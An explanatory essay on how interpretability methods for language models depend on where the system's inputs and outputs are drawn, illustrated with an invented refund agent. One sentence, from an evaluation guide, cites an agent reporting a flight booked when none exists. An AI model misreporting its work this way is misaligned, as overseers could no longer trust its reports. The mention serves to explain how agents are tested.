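# Where a neural network's inputs and outputs begin and end, and why interpretability depends on it

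## What are the inputs and outputs of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and scores every possible next piece. Chatbots and software agents combine this network with ordinary software that prepares the text, picks the next piece, queries databases and stores notes. Interpretability is the attempt to explain why such a system behaves as it does, usually by examining the numbers that the network computes along the way. Explaining a system requires deciding on its boundary, which separates the system from its environment. The interface is the set of variables that cross this boundary, which an analyst treats as inputs and outputs. An analyst can reasonably draw the boundary of a language model in several places, and a sentence that is an output under one choice can be an internal step under another.

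In an invented example, a shop runs a customer-service agent. On Monday a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that she would like her money back. The agent asks when it came, and she says nine days ago. The agent opens the shop's refund policy, which grants a full refund for goods damaged on arrival if the customer asks within 30 days. It writes itself a note ("Damaged on arrival: full refund within 30 days") and issues a refund of £40. The question of why it issued the refund has at least five readings, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the agent works.

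### From text to a next-token score

The network operates on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then replaces each token with its index in a fixed vocabulary. For example, in Willison's *How coding agents work*, "the cat sat on the " becomes six integers.

The next steps are easiest to follow in a small model such as GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which Pakniyat (2026) uses in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*. The model looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token and another 768 for its position, then adds the two lists. This produces a table with one row per token, which passes through twelve layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between rows, and a small network then transforms each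 row separately. For attention, the layer computes three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). The match between one token's query and a second token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes to the first. A mask prevents information from moving from later tokens to earlier ones.

At the end, a final matrix converts each row into 50,257 logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens. Every intermediate value is called an activation, and one run from tokens to logits is called a forward pass. In Pakniyat's equations, a forward pass produces a set of logits at every position in the text, but text generation uses only the last set. "The output of a forward pass" is therefore only part of what the network computes.

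A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. If z_j is the logit of token j and τ is a positive number called the temperature, then

p(j) = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

Suppose the only possible tokens are "refund", with a logit of 3, "replacement", with 2, and "sorry", with 0. At a temperature of 1, their rounded probabilities are 71, 26 and 4 per cent. At 0.5 they are 88, 12 and 0.2 per cent, because a lower temperature shifts probability towards the token with the highest logit. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of zero, by convention, it picks the token with the highest logit, which engineers call greedy decoding. A few lines of code outside the network apply the temperature and make the draw. Two shops with identical weights, text and logits would therefore run agents that behave differently if their temperature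 settings differed.

### From one token to a text

To write more than one token, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), it usually stops when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length. One continuation sampled this way is called a rollout. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. The fortieth token, for example, is sampled from the output of the fortieth pass and is part of the input to the forty-first.

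The next-token function determines the probability of every possible text, although no single pass computes that probability. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses this with the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end.

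Some behaviour exists only across repeated passes through the network. Pakniyat proves that greedy decoding, if nothing stops it, must eventually repeat itself forever. The context can hold only finitely many texts, so one of them must recur, and the same steps then follow again. He takes this to explain the loops that greedy decoding is known to fall into, but the proof doesn't seem enough to explain short ones. A window of 1,024 tokens can hold so many possible texts that the theorem would allow a model to run for longer than the age of the universe before its first repetition. Short loops need some further cause in the weights. Whatever the cause, a loop is a property of a sequence of passes and can't be seen in one pass alone.

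### The prompt that nobody typed

The network received much more than the two short messages the customer typed. Chat systems arrange the conversation in a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the system's operator, the user or the model. The model then continues a document that is formatted as a dialogue and stops where the model's next message should start. OpenAI documents one such template, called harmony, along with a renderer, a program that turns labelled messages into tokens. The library's source code on docs.rs defines separate markers for the start of a message, the end of a message, the end of the model's whole reply and a message from the model to a tool.

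*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), lists what the company's coding agent puts before a user's first message: permissions for running commands, optional instructions from the developer and the user, the current folder and the type of command shell. OpenAI's server adds a system message and determines the order of the opening items, so no single party writes the final prompt. The shop's agent might receive the date, the shop's name, rules on tone and a list of available tools before the message about the cracked kettle.

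Willison calls language models stateless. The network keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the surrounding software has to resend the whole conversation each time the user adds a message. When the customer answers "nine days ago", the network's input also includes her first complaint and its own earlier question.

The context window limits this replay. It is the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that it covers the prompt and the reply together. To stay within the limit, Pakniyat's model of the process drops the oldest tokens. OpenAI's coding agent instead compacts the conversation, replacing the earlier input with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold. One of those items is encrypted, so the software on the user's side passes along input that it cannot read. Either way, words that have left the window can affect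 the next token only through whatever replaces them.

### Why the cache is not an extra input

The key-value cache looks like a memory, which seems odd if the network keeps nothing. To generate token 501, the network needs the keys and values of the 500 tokens before it. It already computed those of the first 499 when it generated token 500, so the software stores them and computes only the keys and values of token 500.

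Pakniyat shows why this is legitimate. The mask stops later tokens from influencing earlier ones, so appending a token leaves every earlier row of the table unchanged at every layer. The stored keys and values are therefore the same as those a fresh pass over the whole text would produce. One can describe the network as a function of the full token sequence or as a function of the cache plus the newest token, and get the same logits either way. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) concludes that, for a model with fixed weights, the cache holds no information beyond the tokens themselves. The cache stores the results of earlier computation, so anyone who has the weights and the exact token sequence of Monday's conversation can delete it and rebuild it.

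In exact arithmetic, a language model would produce the same text with or without the cache, but computers round. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, generated 30 tokens both ways on six models of up to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding, and got identical text every time. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models on school mathematics problems for up to 128 tokens and found that the cached and uncached texts diverged at some point in every case. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order, and in 16-bit arithmetic the order affects the last digits. When Chodavarapu and Xu switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the differences in tokens vanished. Their longer texts gave small errors more chances to change the choice between two nearly tied tokens, but length probably doesn't explain the whole difference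 between the two studies' results, since the models and code also differed. Neither result shows that the cache holds information of its own, and the 32-bit run is good evidence that the two methods differ only in rounding.

Some systems are an exception because they process a document once, in isolation, and later insert its stored keys and values into prompts where other text precedes it. *DARIC* (2026) measures how far these keys and values deviate from those computed with the preceding text, and recomputes some of them to reduce the error. If the shop stored its refund policy this way, the same tokens could yield different logits depending on how the cache was computed. The cache would then be a separate input, and a record of the tokens would not be enough to reproduce the run.

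Because of rounding, a model's output can also depend on other users' requests, which few people would think of as input. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch affects the order of additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces differences between greedy runs of one prompt to this cause. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test that ran one prompt through the model Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. Three batches gave the same text as the solitary run, and a batch of eight diverged at token 58. A test of one prompt shows that this can happen, but not how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found similar variation across types and numbers of processors, and almost none in 32-bit arithmetic. So what other shops' customers ask at the same moment can physically affect the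 kettle conversation. Analysts sensibly treat this influence as noise, but that is still a decision about what belongs to the model's interface.

### Tool calls and the harness

So far the system has produced only text, which cannot issue a refund by itself. The refund depends on the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

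To let a model call tools, the harness lists them in the prompt, with their names and the arguments they take. To call one, the model writes, token by token, a request in the agreed format, such as the name of the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The harness detects the request and halts generation. It may then run checks. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists typical ones: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, and whether a person has to approve the request. If the request passes, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt as new tokens and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another request.

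So the model never opens the policy or accesses the payment system itself. It requests the policy by producing tokens, and its later passes run on a prompt that includes the policy's text. Nothing in the network distinguishes a refund from a sentence about a refund. The harness makes that distinction when it recognises the model's output as a command.

The trajectory of such a run is the ordered sequence of observations and actions, and the transcript is the readable record of prompts, written reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, uses the two words interchangeably but distinguishes them from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database has no reservation. The guide's sample test for a support agent therefore checks both that the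 agent called the refund tool with an amount of at most 100 and that the refund went through.

### Five boundaries

The machinery suggests five places to draw the line, each enclosing the one before.

| Boundary | Inputs | Outputs | Sources of randomness | What lies outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forward pass | The tokens in the context window | Logits for the next token | None in theory; rounding in practice | The sampler, the chat template, the origin of every token in the prompt |
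| Sampled text | The prompt and the sampler's settings | One continuation, up to the stop | The draw at each token; rounding | The software that built the prompt; whatever becomes of the text |
| Conversation | The operator's instructions, the user's messages and any tool results, as they arrive | The model's replies and tool requests | The draws in every reply; the user's reactions to them | The user; the software that executes requests |
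| Agent run | The user's messages, tool results, and notes present at the start | Executed tool calls, stored notes, messages to the user | All of the above; tools that fail, lag or return changed data | The user, the shop's records, the payment system, earlier runs |
| Series of runs with stored memory | Messages and tool results across all runs; the store's first contents; edits by staff | Executed actions and messages across all runs | All of the above; the order of runs and which notes come up | Users, staff, the shop's policy, the training that produced the weights |

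The agent's note has a different role under each boundary in this table. Under the narrowest boundary, it is a string of tokens, each of which becomes an input once the sampler has picked it. As sampled text, it is an output. For the agent run, it is an action, because the harness saves it outside the run. For the series of runs, it is an internal state of the system, just as an activation is internal to the forward pass.

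For a single forward pass, the question about the refund is why the network gave a high logit to the first token of the refund tool's name after this exact sequence of tokens. A good answer identifies the parts of the input and the activations that raised that logit. The policy and the note are already in the prompt, so the answer doesn't cover how they got there.

To ask about the sampled text is to ask why this continuation appeared when the same prompt could have led to others. Suppose the shop's engineers sample 100 rollouts from the prompt and 95 of them request a refund. Then the prompt accounts for the request, and a different sample would probably have changed little. If only four request one, Monday's request was largely due to chance, and the activations can show how it was possible but not why it was sampled that day.

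At the level of the conversation, the interesting variable is what the customer says. If she had answered "nine weeks ago", the agent would presumably have refused the refund. Her second message therefore explains the refund in a sense that no property of the fixed prompt can, because a different answer would have made it a different prompt.

The outcome of an agent run depends on the policy and the harness as well as the model. If the search tool had returned an outdated policy, or if the harness had required a manager's approval above £30, the same model might have ended the same conversation without paying. A single run, such as Monday's, is also weak evidence about the agent that produced it. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of its attempts at a task succeeds three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent.

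To show the widest boundary, the example must continue for a few days. On Wednesday the shop shortens the refund period to 14 days. On Thursday another customer reports that a lamp arrived broken 20 days ago. The harness places Monday's note in the prompt, and the agent issues a refund that the shop no longer grants, without opening the policy. Inspecting Thursday's forward passes might well show, correctly, that the note's tokens raised the refund tool's score. It would not show that the note was true when the agent wrote it, or that nobody updated it on Wednesday. Those facts lie outside Thursday's run, and the shop needs them to prevent the next such refund.

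## What must be chosen before a single forward pass can be explained?

Treating a single forward pass as the system fixes its boundary but leaves open many choices about its inputs and outputs. An analyst still has to choose a quantity to explain, a set of candidate causes, and what it would mean for a cause to be absent. No method explains the logit of every token in the vocabulary in terms of every token in Monday's prompt. The main methods differ in which inputs and outputs they use.

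| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Parts of the prompt, each present or replaced | A share of one output score for each part |
| Activation patching | Two prompts and one activation, copied between their runs | The change in an output score |
| Circuit discovery | The connections between the network's components | A small set of connections that preserves the output |
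| Attribution graph | One prompt, with the attention patterns held fixed | Weighted links from tokens to logits |
| Probe | Activations | A label that the analyst has chosen |
| Steering | An activation plus an added direction | Changed logits or changed text |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A few active features and a reconstruction of the activations |

### Swapping activations between prompts

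In activation patching, an analyst runs the network on two prompts, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and records how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the logits from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer, or for every attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer), shows where the information travels.

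The result covers only what differs between the prompts. Comparing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version would pick out the activations that deal with language. In the kettle conversation, changing "nine days ago" to "nine weeks ago" would show where the network handles the deadline, and changing "cracked" to "blue" would show where it handles damage. Neither change would reveal a component that responds to the refund tool, because the tool appears in both the original and the changed prompt.

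The result also depends on the direction of copying. Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the altered one corrupted. Copying an activation from clean to corrupted, or denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from corrupted to clean, or noising, tests whether the original activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use small logical circuits to show that these tests can give different results. Suppose one component detects damage, another detects that the complaint was made in time, and a third makes a refund more likely only when both are active. If the corrupted prompt meets neither condition, restoring one detector has no effect because the other is still off, but disabling either one in the clean run stops the refund.

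Suppose the network can get the 30-day rule from either the policy or the agent's note. Restoring one of these routes is enough to bring the refund back, but disabling only one has no effect. A noising experiment would then suggest, wrongly, that neither route matters. Real networks have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when an analyst disables the usual head. In one earlier study they cite, the backups replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, which hid most of the original head's effect.

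### Which score to explain

In an invented case, a network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and only three next tokens are possible. Their logits are 4 for Paris, 2 for Rome and 3 for "the". An analyst removes a component, and the logits of Paris and Rome fall by 2 each while that of "the" stays at 3. By the softmax formula, at a temperature of 1, the probability of Paris was

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e³) = 54.6 / 82.1 ≈ 0.67

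and is now

e² / (e² + e⁰ + e³) = 7.4 / 28.5 ≈ 0.26

| Quantity | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of Paris | 4 | 2 |
| Logit of Paris minus logit of Rome | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of Paris | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −0.41 | −1.35 |
| Rank of Paris | First | Second |
| Divergence from the original distribution | 0 | 0.45 |

The component is irrelevant when measured by the logit difference between Paris and Rome, but important when measured by the probability of Paris. Removing it changes the next word to "the" under greedy decoding. Both results are correct, because the component plays no part in why the network ranks Paris above Rome but is a large part of why the next word is the name of a city.

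Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use a similar hypothetical to argue for the logit difference. They imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names. Someone studying how a network picks the right name would want to exclude this head, and subtracting one name's logit from the other's does so. A logit difference also translates directly into relative probability, because a difference of d makes one token e^d times as likely as the other. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), for example, an average difference of 3.5 between two names corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1.

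The other quantities have their own drawbacks. A single logit has an arbitrary zero point: adding 2 to every logit changes no probability, yet an analyst who tracks only the logit of Paris would record an effect. Probability flattens out near 1. Had Paris started with a logit of 10 instead of 4, removing the same component would have lowered its probability by less than one percentage point. Rank jumps when one logit overtakes another and ignores every other change. The divergence in the last row, known as the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, compares the whole distribution before removal (p) with the one after (q):

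D(p‖q) = Σ_j p(j) ln( p(j) / q(j) )

A metric that compares whole output distributions, such as KL divergence, registers a change in any token's probability, including changes the analyst may not care about. The logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the network can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement.

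Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of score could change conclusions about the models of the time. Meng and colleagues had argued that GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2-small, recalls facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda patched the network at different tokens and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle ones. When they corrupted the prompt by substituting a different subject, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last subject token appeared to matter more than the middle ones by probability but less by logit difference.

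Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda tested this on sentences in which John and Mary go to the office and John gives a book to someone, where the right answer is Mary. Researchers had already found two heads in GPT-2-small that lower Mary's score. In the corrupted run, Mary's probability was only 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than that, and one of the two heads fell short of the detection threshold.

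In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda advised computing several scores and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. The logit difference works best when there is an obvious rival answer. At the refund request, the rival to the first token of the refund tool's name could be the start of an apology, a refusal or a question about the order number. Explaining why the agent issued a refund instead of refusing may involve quite different components from explaining why it acted instead of asking for more details.

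### What it means for an input to be absent

Input attribution divides an output score among parts of the prompt. One way to do so is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the score when only the parts in the set S are present, and let n be the number of parts. The share of part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

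where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In words, the analyst adds the parts one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when part i arrives.

Suppose the score is the logit for starting a refund request minus the logit for starting a refusal. The score is 0 with neither the complaint nor the policy in the prompt, 1 with only the complaint, 0 with only the policy and 4 with both. Adding the complaint first raises the score by 1, and adding the policy then raises it by 3. Adding the policy first leaves the score at 0, and adding the complaint then raises it by 4. Averaging each text's contribution over the two orders gives 2.5 for the complaint and 1.5 for the policy, which sum to 4.

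These numbers assume that the analyst removes the policy by leaving a blank space. Suppose the analyst instead replaces it with one that makes all sales final, and the score with the complaint alone becomes −4 while the other three scores stay the same. The complaint now adds −4 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so its share is 0 and the policy gets all 4 points. The network and Monday's prompt are the same in both calculations, but the first compares the shop with one that has no stated policy, and the second with one that has a strict policy.

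Researchers call the stand-in for a missing input a baseline. Integrated gradients, another attribution method, needs one too. It treats the prompt as a long list of numbers x, made up of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that the network looks up for the tokens), and moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x. Along the way it adds up how sensitive the score f is to each number:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

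To get a token's share, the analyst adds up the shares of the numbers in its embedding. The shares of all tokens sum to f(x) − f(x′), the whole difference in output from the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for every baseline, so it can't help the analyst choose one. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. The notes also point out that the straight line is a problem because language is discrete, and a point halfway between two words' embeddings generally isn't the embedding of any word.

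Deleting text doesn't avoid the problem. If an analyst cut the policy out of Monday's prompt, the agent's search request would have no result after it, a sequence the harness would never produce. The network's output might change as much because of the broken format as because of the missing policy.

Activation patching involves the same choice, because someone must choose the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of hiding the subject of a sentence, adding random noise to its embedding or substituting a similar subject. In their tests of factual recall on GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise. They suspected that noise disrupts the network's normal workings as well as hiding information, and the John and Mary sentences gave some evidence for this. With noise, heads that normally directed 0.58 of their attention to the right name gave the two names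 almost equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Substitution swapped the names' roles but left the attention pattern intact. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and recommended substitution where possible. Substitution keeps the prompt realistic, but someone must still choose which realistic alternative to use.

### Tokens, sources and characters

An analyst also has to decide what counts as one part of the input. Single tokens are often too small to be informative. In the kettle prompt, "30" means little without "days", and neither means much without the rest of the sentence. Using smaller parts also takes more computation. Exact Shapley values for 20 sentences require about a million combinations, and for 500 tokens the number of combinations has 151 digits, so practical methods estimate the values from a sample of combinations or use larger parts.

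In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) study context attribution, the task of identifying which passages in the prompt, if any, caused a given statement in the model's output. They use it to check whether a source supports a generated claim, to remove unhelpful context and to detect planted text that manipulates the model. The output being explained is also larger here, a statement rather than a single token. One forward pass is still enough if the statement already exists, because the network can process the prompt and statement together and produce logits at every position. The analyst can then use the chain rule to combine the probabilities of the statement's tokens. This means explaining the probability the network assigns to the statement, not why sampling produced it.

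Grouping can change the shares as well as simplify them. Suppose a refund score of 6 depends on the complaint and on two sentences of the policy, and is 0 if any of the three is missing. If the analyst counts the three separately, each gets a share of 2. If the analyst merges the two policy sentences into one part, the complaint and the policy get 3 each, so the complaint's share rises by half.

Going below the level of words raises a different difficulty, because networks work with tokens and readers see characters. Several token sequences can spell the same text. Suppose the network gives " refund" (with its leading space) a probability of 0.50, " refunds" 0.06 and " re" 0.10, and gives "fund" a probability of 0.40 after " re". The probability that the next token is " refund" is 0.50. The probability that the text continues with those seven characters, counting only these routes, is

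0.50 + 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.60

An explanation of the logit for " refund" covers only the first of these routes. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) addresses how to move from the token description to the character description. The difference between the two affects inputs too. If a prompt breaks off after "refu", a reader sees an unfinished word, but the network receives tokens for a fragment that rarely appeared in training, where the whole word usually had its own token.

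### Circuits and the meaning of "the same output"

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Automated methods search for one by patching connections one by one and keeping those that affect the behaviour. Testing each connection takes roughly one forward pass, so many methods use gradients to estimate the effects instead.

Few circuits reproduce the full network's output exactly, so an analyst has to decide how close is close enough. *A Mechanistic Estimation of Computation Density in Transformer-based LLMs* (2026) counts the connections a given input requires for the output to match the full network's to within an error threshold, and calls this count the trace size. The size of a circuit therefore means little without the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the trade-off by saying they would be more impressed by a circuit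 that recovered 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components than by one that recovered 90 per cent with 10 per cent. An analyst who includes only components that help the right answer can recover more than 100 per cent of the full network's performance, because the full network also contains components that hurt it.

Analysts must also choose values for the rest of the network, so the baseline problem arises inside the network too. They have set unused components to zero, to their average over a dataset, or to their values on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend the last option. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, and values from another prompt tend to keep the network closer to its normal conditions.

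### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a method that traces a single prompt through units that are easier to interpret than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated concepts. The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the small networks that transform each row separately in every layer. The transcoder's units, called features, are active only a few at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. Replacing the original small networks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.

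The graph's input nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, and its output nodes are logits for the next token. Active features lie between them. The weight of a link is the source's activation, a_s, times a connection strength, w_{s→t}. Before the feature's threshold applies, its activation is the sum of its incoming links:

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}

For example, suppose a "broken goods" feature has an activation of 2 and connects to a later "grant refund" feature with a strength of 1.5. It would contribute 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the later feature. If the only other link came from a token and contributed 1, the sum would be 4, and three quarters of it would come from the "broken goods" feature.

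The effects add up this neatly because the method freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from the others, and the denominators used to rescale activations at their values from the actual run. The graph therefore shows what information attention moved, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", their graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, in which the network attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it.

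The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so the researchers add its errors back into the graph as separate nodes. With these corrections, the activations and logits match the original model's exactly on that prompt. The error nodes have no incoming links, so in the graph they are extra, unexplained inputs, even though the network computed their values from the prompt. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin.

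Matching the output exactly also doesn't prove that the two models work in the same way. To test this, the researchers disturbed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The full graphs can have millions of links, so the researchers prune them, and the pruning settings affect what a reader sees. The default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lose about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

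The choice of output node can also be subtle. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Its tokenizer represents capitals with a special "Caps Lock" token, which was already in the prompt, so the token to be explained was "dag". The graph for that token explains the choice of letters, but they are capitalized mostly because of the prompt.

The graph normally contains only active features, so it can miss when a feature being off affects the output. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found features for declining to answer that other features suppress when the network recognises a person's name. They identified these by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Explaining one prompt can therefore still require choosing another to compare it with, even though the graph is built from only one.

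Attribution graphs have since spread beyond the original team. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for models with public weights, and Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups. Other work addresses the frozen attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graph. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, a method that identifies the signals that make a head attend from one token to another. It needs only a single forward pass, without patching or a replacement model. Patching remains useful because changing a feature and observing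 the output is still the direct test of what a graph predicts.

### Reading activations and changing them

Probes and steering each deal with one half of a forward pass. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. A common form computes

p(property | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is an activation vector and training sets the weights w and the constant b. An analyst could collect many complaints, label each one as inside or outside the refund period, and train a probe to recover the label from the activations at the last token. The probe's output is a label that the analyst chose, and the network's logits don't enter into it. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. Later layers may still ignore it.

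Steering starts from the activations and works towards the output. The analyst adds a direction v with strength s to the activations h, giving h + s·v, and observes the effect on the output. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but a large push may create activations that no ordinary prompt would produce. Many steering experiments also judge a generated text instead of the next token's logits, so the output they study comes from sampling over many forward passes instead of from a single one. Researchers now apply both techniques to agents that call tools, where the output may be an action.

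A sparse autoencoder sits in the middle, with activations on both sides. It computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

where x is an activation vector, σ sets most entries to zero, a lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is an attempt to reconstruct x. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. This setup differs from that of a transcoder, which predicts what a component of the network will output from what goes into it. The definition of a sparse autoencoder's feature involves neither the prompt nor the logits. To say what a feature means, an analyst has to connect it to one or the other.

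### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Analysts usually describe a feature from the input side, by collecting texts that strongly activate it and having a language model summarise what they have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two output-side methods. One multiplies the feature's direction by the network's final matrix to see which tokens it favours. The other amplifies the feature and records which logits change most. One feature in the paper was active mainly on text about business and competition, and amplifying it promoted the concept of war. Neither the input description nor the output description would have been enough alone, since the feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

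Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran an input test and an output test on descriptions of features and neurons from four models. For the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. For the output test, a judge model read three sets of generated texts and had to pick the set produced by amplifying the described feature. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and output-side descriptions did better on the output test, often by large margins, up to 15 to 30 per cent. Combining the two kinds generally gave the best results on both tests. They also compared the two kinds by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13. In the rest, one was broader than the other or the two complemented each other.

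Input-side descriptions also depend on which texts the analyst searches. If no text in the dataset activates a feature, researchers call it dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-side descriptions to write new prompts for 1,850 such features in the model Gemma-2 2B. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, and 9 per cent of those from the MLPs, the small networks within each layer. The activated features had therefore been dead only relative to the dataset, and for 73 per cent of them, a prompt containing just the start-of-text marker and one other token was enough. But output-side descriptions can express a feature only in terms of tokens, so they may fail for one that tracks, say, position in a sentence.

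In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) turned the distinction into two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score measures how often the tokens that activate the feature are on that list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how far the listed tokens rise in rank and probability. In two sizes of Gemma 2, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and almost no effect on the listed tokens. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Few features scored highly on both.

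The difference matters for steering. One feature was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it did nothing at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature with a high output score for "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Across many features, keeping only those with the highest output scores raised the average number of listed tokens per generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of this gain is to be expected, because the filter and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

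A test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent, because a language model rates the texts for the concept, fluency and adherence to instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores published with the benchmark for sparse autoencoders, but their own run without the filter had already beaten those scores. Compared with that run, the filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (about 1.2). Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in the published results. Output scores help to choose features for steering, but by less than the reported two- to threefold improvement suggests.

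Many steering methods still choose features from the input side, selecting those whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this across several methods and tasks and found that the most strongly correlated features were not the best set for steering. A feature can strongly predict that a customer is about to get a refund but have little effect on whether the customer gets one.

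## Is a model's written reasoning an output or part of its computation?

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is text that works towards an answer before giving it. Suppose someone asks such a model for 17 × 24. It writes "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408." and then answers 408. An analyst might examine the forward pass that produced the answer, treat all the earlier text as input, and find only attention heads that copy 408 from that text. This account of the pass would be correct, but it wouldn't explain how the model multiplied. The multiplication happened in earlier passes, which produced 340, then 68, then the sum, and later passes received each result as sampled text.

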